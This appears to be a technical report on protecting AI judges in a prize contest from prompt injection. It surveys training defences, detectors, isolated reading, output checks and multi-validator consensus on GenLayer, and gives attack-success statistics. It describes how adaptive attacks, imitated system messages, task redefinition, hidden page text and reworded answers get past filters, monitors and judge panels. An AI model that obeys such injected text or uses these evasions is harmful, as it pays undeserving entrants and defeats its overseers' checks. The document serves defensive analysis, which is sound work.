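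SecAlign, a successor, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same manipulated input, so that it prefers the answer that does the intended task to the one that obeys the injection. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applies the method to larger models. On SEP, which tests whether models obey instructions placed in data, the method cut attack success against Qwen3.6-27B from 98.9 to 6.4 percent. Scores on seven measures of ordinary ability fell by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

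SecAlign protected a smaller model much less. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), the developers of a competing method trained Qwen3-8B with SecAlign on their own mix of data. The attack success rate on SEP fell only from 72.0 to 49.9 percent, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 80.4 to 75.6 percent.

Adaptive attacks defeated both methods. Known hand-written attacks almost never worked against StruQ, but attacks that a program optimised using the model's internals succeeded about 60 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against StruQ in every case they tried, and they raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo from 2 to 96 percent. Most of their successful attacks on these models imitated messages from the system.

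*SecPO* (2026) includes adaptive attacks in training. Its developers generated strong injections against Llama-3.1-8B and trained the model to resist them. The average success rate of three adaptive attacks fell from 92.6 to 9.2 percent, and the model remained about as useful as an undefended one. This is far better than earlier methods achieved under adaptive attack, although the developers chose the attacks themselves. They also saved the injections and reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B, so others can do the same instead of generating new ones.

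Training of this kind can also make a model treat harmless text as an attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links it to shortcuts that lead to false refusals, less reasoning and worse results on harmless inputs. For example, a photographer's page on how to develop film is full of commands, and a judge with such a shortcut could mark it down. Developers should therefore include honest entries written as instructions when comparing models. A developer who rents a model can choose one whose provider has done this kind of training.

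### Screening with a detector

A detector examines the text before the judge model receives it. Many detectors are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known injections. PromptArmor instead prompts a large language model to find and remove injected text. DataSentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and instructs it to ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it, and DataSentinel flags the text.

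Detectors are easy to add, but their results vary widely. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) tested PromptArmor, a detector that used GPT-4 to screen the text. It resisted two simple kinds of attack only 24 to 41 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 26 percent for an undefended model and 92 to 98 percent for the specially trained model that the paper introduces. PromptArmor did better against requests for harmful content, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4's safety training. A request for a 9 out of 10 isn't harmful in that sense, so this strength is of little use to the contest.

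Nasr and colleagues got past three detectors, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90 percent of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71 percent of the time. Their search program received each detector's confidence score, which an entrant would not normally have. They still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they block unsophisticated attacks.

The attack on DataSentinel is especially relevant to judging because the model's only output was a label. The system instructed the model to label a text as positive or negative, and the attack redefined the task so that the model labeled texts as spam or ordinary messages. The model did the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, and DataSentinel did not flag the attack. An entrant who claims that the sponsor has revised the guidelines is trying to redefine the judging task in a similar way.

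An injection may also contain no instruction for a detector to find. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* points out that current defences assume an injection is an instruction, so DataSentinel can't detect a false statement that the model is only meant to accept as true. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that filters recognise orders by their command words, while other manipulated content shows up only in a comparison of several models' verdicts. False statements don't always work, though. The forensic paper cites a test by Thornton in which comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Those models could check the code itself, whereas the contest's model can't check who took a photograph.

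When few entrants cheat, a detector can flag more honest entries than manipulated ones. Suppose 4 of 400 entries contain an injection, and the detector catches 90 percent of them but also flags 3 percent of honest entries. It will flag about 12 honest entries and three or four manipulated ones, so the contest shouldn't disqualify an entry because of a flag alone.

### A filter tested on judges in eight languages

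*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, from July 2026, tested PromptArmor on models acting as judges. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B rated how relevant passages were to search queries from TREC 2022, a standard collection with human ratings. The researchers added text to the passages in Arabic, English, Hebrew, Irish, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese, then measured overrating, where the judge rates a passage as more relevant than the human assessors did. The table gives the lowest and highest overrating rates across the eight languages.

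| Added text | GPT-OSS, unfiltered | GPT-OSS, filtered | Qwen3, unfiltered | Qwen3, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the judge | 18–69% | 19–25% | 31–62% | 28–30% |
| The search query itself | 25–31% | 19–21% | 30–38% | 28–30% |
| A reworded query | No figure | 19–23% | No figure | 27–32% |
| Natural but irrelevant text | No figure | 18–24% | No figure | 28–35% |

Instructions worked best in English on GPT-OSS and in Russian on Qwen3, while instructions in Swahili did not raise GPT-OSS's overrating. A contest that accepts entries in several languages therefore has to test its judge in each of them.

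PromptArmor removed instructions in every language, which a list of forbidden words could hardly do. It left most copies of the query in place, because the models didn't classify a passage containing the query's words as an attack. The researchers then told the filter to look for such copies, and it removed nearly all of them. When they adapted the attack by having a model reword the query, some of the new versions got through. Irrelevant text that read like an ordinary passage was the hardest to remove.

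The filter's remaining weakness is clearer for Qwen3 than for GPT-OSS. The paper gives two rates of overrating for unaltered passages, 19 and 22 percent for GPT-OSS and 23 and 26 percent for Qwen3. After filtering, GPT-OSS's rate stayed within a few points of either figure under every attack, while Qwen3's reached 35 percent. The researchers did not report how the judges rated unaltered passages after filtering, so part of the remaining overrating may come from the filter, which sometimes deleted or changed honest text. GPT-OSS also underrated up to 8 percent of passages after filtering, compared with 3 or 5 percent of unaltered passages.

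In the contest, the equivalent of copying the query would be repeating the guidelines' wording in the description. Entrants have that wording because a fair contest publishes its guidelines. A filter that deleted every sentence resembling a guideline would also delete honest entrants' explanations of how their work meets the guidelines.

### Letting a second model read the text

Isolated reading keeps the entrant's words away from the model that gives the verdict. A second model, the reader, fills in a fixed form about the entry. Ordinary code discards any answer of the wrong type, and the judge model receives only the completed form. An instruction in the entry then can't reach the judge, even if no model recognises it as an instruction. This protection fails if the developer adds a free-text field for a summary, because the reader could copy the instruction into it.

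The reader can still return false values. An entrant who gained full control of the reader would get the score of the best record the form allows. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 different records, and the entrant needs only one that earns a 7. The protection depends on how many answers a person or code can verify. A publication date is easy to verify, but asking whether the composition is original in effect makes the reader a judge with the hostile text in its prompt.

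CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses isolation to protect agents. According to *CourtGuard* (2025), it prevents a model that handles untrusted text from accessing sensitive data, but this limits what people can use the model for. The limitation is more serious in judging, where reading the untrusted text closely is often the whole task.

### Why a judge is harder to contain than an agent

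Limiting a model's actions protects an agent far better than it protects a judge. The developer of an agent that summarises emails can stop it from sending files. In a contest where the model's score alone releases the prize, the developer can't prohibit high scores, because good entries deserve them.

Injected instructions also tend to be easier to spot in an agent's input than in a judge's. A request to send a file has nothing to do with summarising an email, whereas a request for a high score concerns the judge's task. A judge also can't skip the suspicious part of an entry, because that part may contain the evidence the guidelines ask for.

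| Defence | Effect in an agent | Effect in a judge |
|---|---|---|
| No access to tools or secrets | Prevents unwanted actions and data theft | Protects any tools the judge has, but not the score |
| Confirmation by a person | Takes a moment for a rare, risky action | The person has to assess the entry again |
| Comparing tool calls | Reveals actions that came from the data and not from the user | No tool calls to compare |
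| Marking, ranking and fine-tuned separation | Weaken injected instructions | Weaken injected instructions, but not false claims or persuasion |
| Detectors | Stop many simple attacks | Stop many simple attacks, but may flag or alter honest entries |
| Isolated reading | Keeps outside text from choosing the agent's actions | Works for facts that someone can verify, but hardly for quality |

MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an instruction in the data. A developer could adapt the idea by asking the judge model for a plain summary of an entry and checking whether the summary includes an unrequested score, but this would detect only crude injected instructions. Even for agents, adaptive attacks got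 past MELON 76 percent of the time, and 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked.

David C cites a rule of thumb, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. An entrant has no right to award prizes, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid the contest to pay based on a score from a model that has read the entry, unless something outside the model confirms the result.

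### What the laboratories' figures measure

Recent models resist injected instructions far better than those of a year ago, according to figures that laboratories publish in system cards and research posts. Anthropic tested its Chrome browser agent with an automated attacker that combined many known techniques. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report results from later Anthropic system cards. The figures for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's post on GPT-Red and Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

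| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser agent, each attempt by the automated attacker | 8.0% succeeded; 1.4% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, each attempt | 31.5% succeeded; 0.5% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | None succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5 | General injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% succeeded, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |
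| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injections written by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's robustness scores, higher is better | 99.99% for direct and 97.13% for indirect injections |

The rows don't form a ranking. Opus 4.8 appears weaker than the older Opus 4.5, but the tests differed, and Opus 4.8 does better than earlier models in VentureBeat's table. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only one route of attack, using attacks the company already knew. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic calls the model its most robust so far on an external test of indirect injection.

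If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all such situations, finding no successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

Most of these tests concern agents, and Anthropic reports its injection results for Opus 5 under "Agentic safety". An attack usually counts as a success if the model takes a forbidden action, so the figures don't measure how often an injection would raise a judge's score from 6 to 7. For Opus 4.8, safeguards around the model provided most of the protection, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic's claim of near immunity for Opus 5 applies to the company's own software. A developer who builds a judge on the bare model may not have the same safeguards.

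The contest should still choose a recent model, since resistance to injected instructions is useful in a judge too. The gap between direct and indirect injections matters for that choice because any injection in the contest's linked page would be indirect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap in GPT-5.6, which resisted attacks in the chat better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

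### Whether a full fix is possible

In December 2025, David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that there is a good chance developers will never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Marking, training and detection all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection, and designers to rely on safeguards in ordinary code. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also conceded that month that the problem may never be fully solved.

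By July 2026, OpenAI had become more hopeful about training. Its researchers trained GPT-Red, the automated attacker, alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks, so each side forced the other to improve. In a test on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the model's general abilities did not suffer. It expects more computing power to produce stronger attackers, which can then be used to train more robust models.

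Both views can be right because they apply different standards. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection whatever the attacker types, while training lowers a failure rate measured with particular attacks. GPT-Red broke nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5, and the company writes that further training has kept turning up new threats to existing models. A later attacker might therefore break GPT-5.6 too. Still, a failure rate of 0.05 percent is low enough for many uses, particularly if an attacker gets few tries and gains little from a success.

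Preventing a judge model from ever obeying instructions in an entry would solve only part of the problem, because the model would still have to determine which of the entry's claims to accept.

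## Checking the output before the system acts on it

After the judge model answers, ordinary code can check the verdict before the system transfers any money. Most programs already check the answer's format, because code written to read a number fails when it gets a paragraph. A manipulated verdict passes a format check easily, because the entrant wants an 8 in the score field and a successful injection puts it there in the format the contract requires.

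The table lists possible checks for the contest, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | The answer parses as JSON | Truncated answers, stray text | Anything well formed |
| Right type | The score is a whole number | The word "eight" | A wrong number |
| Allowed value and range | The score lies between 0 and 10 | A score of 95 | A false 8 |
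| Internal consistency | The analysis supports the score | A 9 next to a list of serious faults | A false score with an analysis to match |
| Support in the source | Each reason quotes the saved page | Invented evidence | False statements on the page, quotations out of context |
| Independent derivation | Another node scores the entry itself | Errors and lies at one node | Whatever affects both nodes |

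Models now pass the first three checks almost every time, whether or not their answers are right. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), the median model followed the required format in 97.5 percent of cases, but even models that did so more than 97 percent of the time got 17 to 31 percent of the individual values wrong. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had four open models turn 300 restaurant orders into JSON. With the format enforced, every answer was valid. The best model, gpt-oss-120B, got 81 percent of the orders exactly right, about the same as without enforcement. The weakest, Gemma-2-2B, got 2 percent right, and in 42 percent of all cases it accepted an order that it should have stopped, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. The models made these errors without being attacked. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) says that enforcing a format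 changes the validity of the output but not its reliability.

Li advises systems to fail closed, which means taking no action when a check fails, and to log both the model's output and the result of the check. In the contest, a failed check should not count as a score of 0. Otherwise a rival who can post on an entrant's page could make the entry lose just by breaking the format.

Code can check that the fields of an output are consistent if they have a fixed relation. In GenLayer's sample contract for football matches, the model returns both the score and the winner, so a score of 2:1 must come with the first team as the winner. Asking only for the score and letting the code work out the winner would be safer still. Checking a written analysis against a number usually takes another model. Analyses and verdicts do sometimes disagree. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes judges that named a student's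 key error and still gave too many points, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found explanations that contradicted the model's own yes-or-no verdict.

A manipulated model will often write an analysis that fits the false score. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose between two answers, then argued for the one the model had rejected. The models reversed 49 percent of their verdicts, often with a new justification that had little in common with the first. The models had reported high confidence in verdicts that were easy to overturn, so a confidence field adds little to a check.

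Checking that the source supports the verdict is harder. If the model has to quote the work for each guideline, code can search the saved page for the quotation. The code should search only text visible to a visitor, because otherwise a hidden sentence could serve as evidence.

### A validator that checks only the form

GenLayer's documentation includes a validator as an example of what not to do. The leader reports whether something is authentic, and the validator accepts the report if it meets three conditions:

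- The decision is "authentic", "suspicious" or "inconclusive".
- The confidence is a whole number from 0 to 100.
- The summary is not empty.

Suppose a contract uses this validator to check whether a photograph is genuine. In the honest case, the leader's model finds the camera's original file on the photographer's page and returns "authentic", a confidence of 85 and a sentence about the file. In the manipulated case, the page has no such file and the correct decision is "suspicious", but the leader submits the same report. The validator accepts both reports because it never opens the page. Its format checks are also loose. It accepts a single space as a summary, and it accepts the value "true" as a confidence because Python treats that value as a whole number.

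GenLayer writes that a validator that checks only the format of the leader's answer "is not performing consensus". Running it on more nodes does not verify the answer's content.

The recommended validator repeats the leader's whole task. It fetches the page, queries its own model and compares its decision with the leader's. It ignores the summaries because two models will word them differently. Whether this exposes the false report depends on how the manipulation happened.

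| How the leader arrived at "authentic" | Validator that checks the form | Validator that derives the answer again |
|---|---|---|
| Its model found good evidence | Accepts | Accepts, unless its own model errs |
| It invented the answer | Accepts | Rejects, because its own model returns "suspicious" |
| Its model obeyed a hidden instruction on the page | Accepts | Accepts if the instruction also works on its own model |

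GenLayer also allows a validator to judge the leader's answer without producing one of its own. This suits summaries, since two good summaries of an article can differ in every sentence. The validator must still read the article and decide whether the leader's summary meets explicit criteria, such as adding nothing the article doesn't contain. A validator that only checks whether the summary has two or three sentences is checking its form, not its content. For scores, classifications and settlements, GenLayer recommends that validators almost always derive the answer themselves.

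When a validator judges the leader's answer against the source, the leader's text goes into the validator's prompt, so a dishonest leader can include instructions to the validator's model. A developer who uses this method should give that text its own row in the prompt inventory.

### What a restricted format achieves

Checking the format is still worthwhile because it limits what a false verdict can do. A yes-or-no field can't carry a payout address or a command. If the contest's code takes the address from the entry record and fixes the size of the prize, a manipulated score can get an undeserving entrant paid once, but it can't send the whole fund elsewhere. The limit on the payment matters as much as the format, because Freysa's model could release the entire pool just by calling the wrong function.

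*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) measured this benefit in agents that used isolated reading. The reader could pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. Without protection, attacks succeeded 32 percent of the time against a shopping agent, 63 percent against a calendar agent and 99 percent against an agent that repairs software. None succeeded with the restriction. The shopping and calendar agents worked as well as before, but the software agent solved 45 percent of its tasks instead of 68 percent, probably because it needed the written description of the fault.

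The values that the reader passes on can still be false, and the researchers state that their method does not prevent deception. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* likewise recommends fixed formats but warns that, together with isolation, they "greatly reduce, but don't fully remove" the risk. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) describes hidden text in an exam file that influences models' answers even to simple multiple-choice questions, where the model only chooses among a few letters.

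In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) tested models that can return only a probability, an option or a score. They cite earlier work in which injected instructions steered only 1.8 percent of the decisions of one such model, TypeSafe's Jev. In their own tests, outside comments that argued for a different reading of the case, without giving instructions or adding facts, overturned 34.7 percent of Jev's correct decisions and 47 to 67 percent of those of five other models. The conditions favored the attacker, who could use up to ten comments and 100 queries per case and could see the model's probabilities.

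Free-text fields need separate care because a website that displays the model's analysis, which the contest stores, could run any script it contains. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, part of a list of security risks, covers this kind of harm and distinguishes it from overreliance, or trusting outputs to be accurate. Trusting a well-formed but false score of 8 is overreliance, so a contract can handle the model's outputs correctly in OWASP's sense and still pay the wrong entrant.

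Auditors who want a standard name for missing output checks can use *CWE-1426*, added in July 2024 to MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. The entry describes a product that does not sufficiently validate a generative model's output against its "intended security, content, or privacy policy". It warns that developers may overestimate input filters and the model's training. It recommends treating the output as untrusted, comparing outputs by meaning and monitoring them from outside the system.

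A validator that checks only the output's form fits that description, but MITRE discourages using the number to classify real vulnerabilities because people often misapply it. For most prompt injection, the entry points to command injection (CWE-77) instead. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, added in April 2026, also lists CWE-1427, for prompts built so that the model can't distinguish a user's text from the developer's. An audit report should therefore describe the missing check in words rather than rely on a number.

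### Comparing decisions near a threshold

Validators that recompute a score need a rule for how far two scores may differ. GenLayer's sample contract allows a difference of 1, but if either node gives a 0, which means rejection, the other must too. An entry needs at least a 7 to win the prize, but the rule doesn't account for this threshold. If the leader gives a 7 and a validator gives a 6, they count as agreeing, and the entry wins because the contract keeps the leader's score. A dishonest leader could therefore award the prize to an entry that honest nodes score at 6, or deny it to one they score at 7.

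If the leader happens to give a 7 to the earlier entry, whose scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, a validator with the same spread of scores accepts that result about 80 percent of the time under the sample's rule. A validator that instead checks whether both scores fall on the same side of 7 accepts it about 20 percent of the time. Prices have the same problem. GenLayer's price example tolerates a 2 percent difference, so 99.50 and 101 count as a match even if a market pays out only above 100.

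The check should therefore compare the decision the contract will act on. A developer can keep the tolerance as an additional condition for the stored score. The drawback is more disagreement over close cases, where verdicts often change on a rerun anyway. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev five times on RiceChem, a set of student chemistry answers. Every verdict that changed had an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two closely matched models and found that 21.2 percent of single outcomes changed on an identical rerun. It warns against contracts that depend on individual passes, since they put a threshold on the unstable part of the result.

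When most validators reject a result, GenLayer's network picks another leader and tries again. If the nodes still can't agree, the transaction changes nothing. The contest's rules need to cover entries left undecided this way, for example by having a person judge them.

### Why a second reader shares the exposure

A second model protects against a dishonest leader much better than against a manipulated page, because both models read the same page. Adding more models doesn't remove the text that misleads them. Al Masoud and colleagues cite work by Raina and colleagues in which short phrases found with small models also inflated the scores given by large judges.

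The same attack can fool different judges on most of the same questions. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which seven judges received the same 600 questions with the correct answers. Instead of an answer, the attacker submitted the question in slightly different words. OpenAI's o1 accepted 99.8 percent of these submissions and Google's Gemma accepted 80.2 percent, so at least 80 percent must have fooled both.

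The problem was partly the prompt, which told the judge to return 1 if the input "aligns with the question" and 0 if it stated a different answer. A reworded question aligns with the question and states no answer, so a model that followed the prompt closely would accept it. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the fewest reworded questions, which the researchers attribute to its weaker grasp of language. Nodes that use the same prompt are exposed to the same gaps in it, even if they run models from different companies.

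### Judging again with something changed

Running the judge again reveals more if the second run changes something the attacker doesn't control. Liu and colleagues define a blind attack as a submission written without knowledge of the correct answer, which leaves the verdict independent of that answer:

$$\mathrm{Eval}(q,\hat a,a)\perp a\mid q,\hat a$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\hat a$ the submission and $a$ the correct answer. Their counterfactual evaluation tests for this independence. The judge assesses the submission once against the correct answer and once against a deliberately false one, such as "Penguin" for the name of a backing group. If the judge accepts the submission only against the correct answer, it counts as correct. If the judge accepts it both times, the system flags an attack. If the judge rejects it against the correct answer, it counts as wrong.

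| Judge | Attacks accepted, ordinary judging | Attacks accepted, counterfactual check added | Correct answers accepted, check added | F1 score for detecting attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 0.3% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 0.2% | 95.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.8% | 21.2% | 87.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.2% | 2.5% | 92.5% | 85.2% |
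| Mistral 7B | 77.7% | 44.2% | 75.7% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2% | 5.5% | 20.2% | 52.4% |

The F1 score is high only if the judge flags most attacks and few other submissions. Llama let few attacks through but was useless as a judge, because it flagged 375 of the 600 correct answers as attacks.

The stronger models' excellent results cover only attacks that reworded the question, and the prompt for the second run explicitly told the judge to return 1 for a rephrased question. Other attacks may be harder to detect, especially if the attacker knows about the second run. "Penguin" is easy to recognise as a false answer, so a plausible wrong name would make a more realistic test. Above all, the method needs a known correct answer, as in an exam, so it can't be used for an open prediction market.

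The contest has no correct answer either, but the organiser could score each entry again under the wrong guidelines. A photograph of a harbour in winter should score badly under guidelines for a poem about summer, so an entry that gets an 8 under both sets deserves a closer look. Nobody has tested this variant, and it could raise false alarms because a judge may keep its verdict even when the substance changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) compared judges at a setting where they scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts after harmless edits but only 0.319 for changing them when the substance changed. The organiser would first have to measure how often clean entries keep a high score under the wrong guidelines.

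Wang and colleagues remove the outside text instead. Their Provenance Gate asks the model for a decision based only on the case record and additions from authorised sources. If the outside comments lead to a different decision, the system keeps the one made without them and holds the change. This blocked every attack they replayed and needed at most one extra query. Unauthorised text can't affect the final decision, so the system doesn't have to recognise an attack. The gate also excludes a stranger's accurate report that an entrant copied the work, unless someone authorised confirms it.

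In the contest, the gate could neutralise the description and any comments on the page. It can't protect against the entrant's own work, because there is nothing to score without it.

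## How far agreement among several models protects a verdict

A judge model has to read the entrant's own work, but the system can ask several models instead of one. If one model gives a weak entry an 8 and four others give it a 5, a majority vote saves the sponsor's money. A panel, meaning several models or several runs of one model whose verdicts the system combines, protects a verdict well when its members fail on different entries. It protects far less when they fail on the same ones, which injected text can cause because every member reads it.

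### How GenLayer's validators reach a decision

GenLayer runs such a panel for every verdict. In the contest, it would work as follows.

1. The leader fetches the entrant's page, queries its model and proposes a result, such as a score of 8.
2. Each validator receives the proposal and checks it, usually by repeating the task.
3. Each validator commits to a vote without showing it. In a typical scheme of this kind, it publishes a hash of the vote and a random number.
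4. When all validators have committed, they reveal their votes, and anyone can check the votes against the hashes.
5. If a majority accepts, the contract receives the leader's result. The network doesn't automatically store the scores that the validators calculated.
6. If a majority rejects, another leader tries. If the nodes still can't agree, the result is "undetermined" and the contract stays as it was.

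GenLayer offers developers five ways to compare results.

| Comparison | When a validator accepts | Typical use | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Both results are identical once code has put them in a standard form | Stable data, yes-or-no decisions | Trivial differences cause rejections |
| Selected fields | The fields that matter are identical | Match results with a written analysis | Nobody checks the other fields |
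| Numerical tolerance | The numbers are close enough | Prices, quality scores | The tolerance can straddle a payment threshold |
| Comparison by a model | The validator's model finds both answers equivalent under a stated principle | Long answers | The leader's text enters a prompt |
| Judgement against the source | The validator's model finds that the leader's answer meets the criteria | Summaries | The leader's text enters a prompt |

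When a model does the comparison, node operators can rewrite the comparison prompt to suit their model. This may improve the comparisons, but two validators can then apply different definitions of "equivalent".

Validators can also agree on a failure. In GenLayer's sample code, two temporary errors, such as timeouts, count as agreement, while an error by a language model counts as disagreement and forces another attempt. An honest entrant can therefore lose the prize if a page is offline when the validators try to load it and they agree on the error, which is another reason to judge from a saved copy.

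GenLayer was still using test networks in 2026. It announced one called Bradbury in January and planned another, Clarke, before final security audits and the main network. The earlier Asimov network ran no production contracts, and its validators used subsidised models. GenLayer describes their choice of model as "trivial", whereas in Bradbury it becomes the main concern. In July, The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reported the launch of a standard for settling disputes between AI agents through GenLayer and two other services, Kleros and UMA. The article discloses a business link to a company it covers. Security depends heavily on how varied the models on a live network would be, which these announcements don't establish.

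### What sealed votes prevent

Sealed votes stop validators from copying one another. *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (2025), a blog post that sets out the theory behind GenLayer, compares the danger to a beauty contest described by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which people vote for the face they expect others to choose. If validators could see earlier votes, the easiest strategy would be to repeat them. The post argues that when votes are hidden, validators have only the evidence in common, so evaluating it honestly is the best way to match strangers' votes. Short voting windows make secret agreements harder still, and anyone can appeal to a larger panel.

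The argument holds for copied votes, but validators all receive the leader's proposal before they vote, so a lazy operator can accept every proposal without running a model and will usually be in the majority. Validators also read the same page, and sealing their votes does not protect them from a hidden sentence in it.

The network can penalise a validator that resists an injection. According to the post, validators that dissent lose some of their deposit. If a hidden sentence fools four validators out of five, the fifth is the dissenter. An operator who loses money this way has a reason to switch to whatever model most others use, which would reduce the variety of models in the network. Nobody has measured whether operators do this.

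### The case from the jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each juror is right with a probability above one half, and the jurors err independently, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, with the probability approaching 1. *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* relies on this theorem but replaces each juror's probability of being right with $p$, the chance that a validator votes with the majority that an unlimited number of validators would produce. The post states that votes converge on the majority view of the validators, which may or may not be true.

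Some validators may be malicious. If they make up a share $a$ of the panel and always vote against the majority view, that view can expect a share $(1-a)p$ of the votes. It needs at least half, which gives the post's condition:

$$p \geq \frac{1}{2(1-a)}$$

With 10 percent malicious validators, $p$ must be at least 0.556, and with 30 percent, it must be at least 0.714. At these values the expected vote is a tie, so in practice $p$ has to be higher.

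The condition applies to large panels. If 30 percent of a large network is malicious and the protocol draws five validators at random, malicious validators hold a majority in 16 percent of draws, however good the honest models are. GenLayer relies on appeals to larger panels to correct such cases.

An entrant who plants text on a page doesn't need a single malicious validator, because the text changes how the honest ones vote. Let $q$ be the probability that the text fools a given voter. If $n$ voters, an odd number, err independently, the text fools a majority with probability

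$$\sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,q^{i}(1-q)^{n-i}$$

Adding voters lowers the risk if the text fools each voter less than half the time, and raises it if the text fools each voter more than half the time. When the probability of fooling each voter is $q=0.3$, the text fools a majority of five 16 percent of the time, about half the risk with a single model, and a majority of eleven 8 percent of the time. When that probability is 0.6, the text fools a majority of five 68 percent of the time, a majority of eleven 75 percent and a majority of 101 about 98 percent.

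The post's version of the theorem still holds in that second case, because it guarantees that validators will agree, not that their verdict will be true. The majority view of an unlimited panel is now the false verdict. Each validator votes for it with probability 0.6, and the network converges on it with growing certainty.

GenLayer's procedure is slightly stricter than a simple vote, since the leader and a majority of validators must reach the same result. Suppose five validators check each leader, and all six nodes err independently with probability $q$ in every round. With $q=0.3$, a round accepts the false verdict 5 percent of the time and the true one 59 percent of the time. If the network keeps changing leaders until it accepts a result, the false verdict wins 8 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent in a simple vote of five. With $q=0.6$, it wins 76 percent of the time, compared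 with 68. Changing leaders therefore has a similar effect to adding voters, in that the more likely verdict becomes even more likely to win.

### Why separate random seeds aren't enough

*The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* claims that validators running the same model cast statistically independent votes if each uses its own random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. It compares the votes to two rolls of the same die, where a bias in the die affects both rolls but neither roll influences the other. The post treats shared bias as a separate problem and proposes using different prompts to reduce it.

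The claim is right for a fixed prompt, provided the model actually samples. At temperature 0 the seed has no effect, so five copies of a model give the same verdict, apart from rounding differences. But a contest judges many entries, and nobody knows in advance which of them contain text that will fool the model. If an entry fools one validator, it is therefore more likely to fool the next, just as rolling a six with a die drawn from a mix of fair dice and dice loaded towards six makes another six more likely.

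Suppose one in five manipulated entries contains text that fools each voter with probability 0.95, and the text in the others fools each voter with probability 0.1. On average, the text fools a voter 27 percent of the time. A developer who measured that average and applied the theorem would predict the risk in the first row below, but the second row shows the actual risk.

| | 1 voter | 5 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
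|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk predicted from the average | 27% | 13% | 5% | Below 0.1% |
| Actual risk | 27% | 21% | 20% | 20% |

The panel removes almost all the failures caused by weak attack text but none of those caused by strong text, so the risk stays at one in five however many validators vote. In this example, that is true even if the seeds are perfectly independent, because all the validators judge the same entry.

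### How many votes a panel is worth

The correlation between the errors of panel members shows how much they fail together. It is 0 if one member's error reveals nothing about another's and 1 if they always err together. The average of $k$ votes fluctuates less than a single vote, but correlation weakens this effect. If each pair of voters has correlation $r$, the average fluctuates as much as that of

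$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent votes. This is the effective number of votes. In the example with strong and weak text, $r$ is 0.59, so five validators are worth 1.5 votes, and no number of validators would be worth more than $1/r$, or 1.7.

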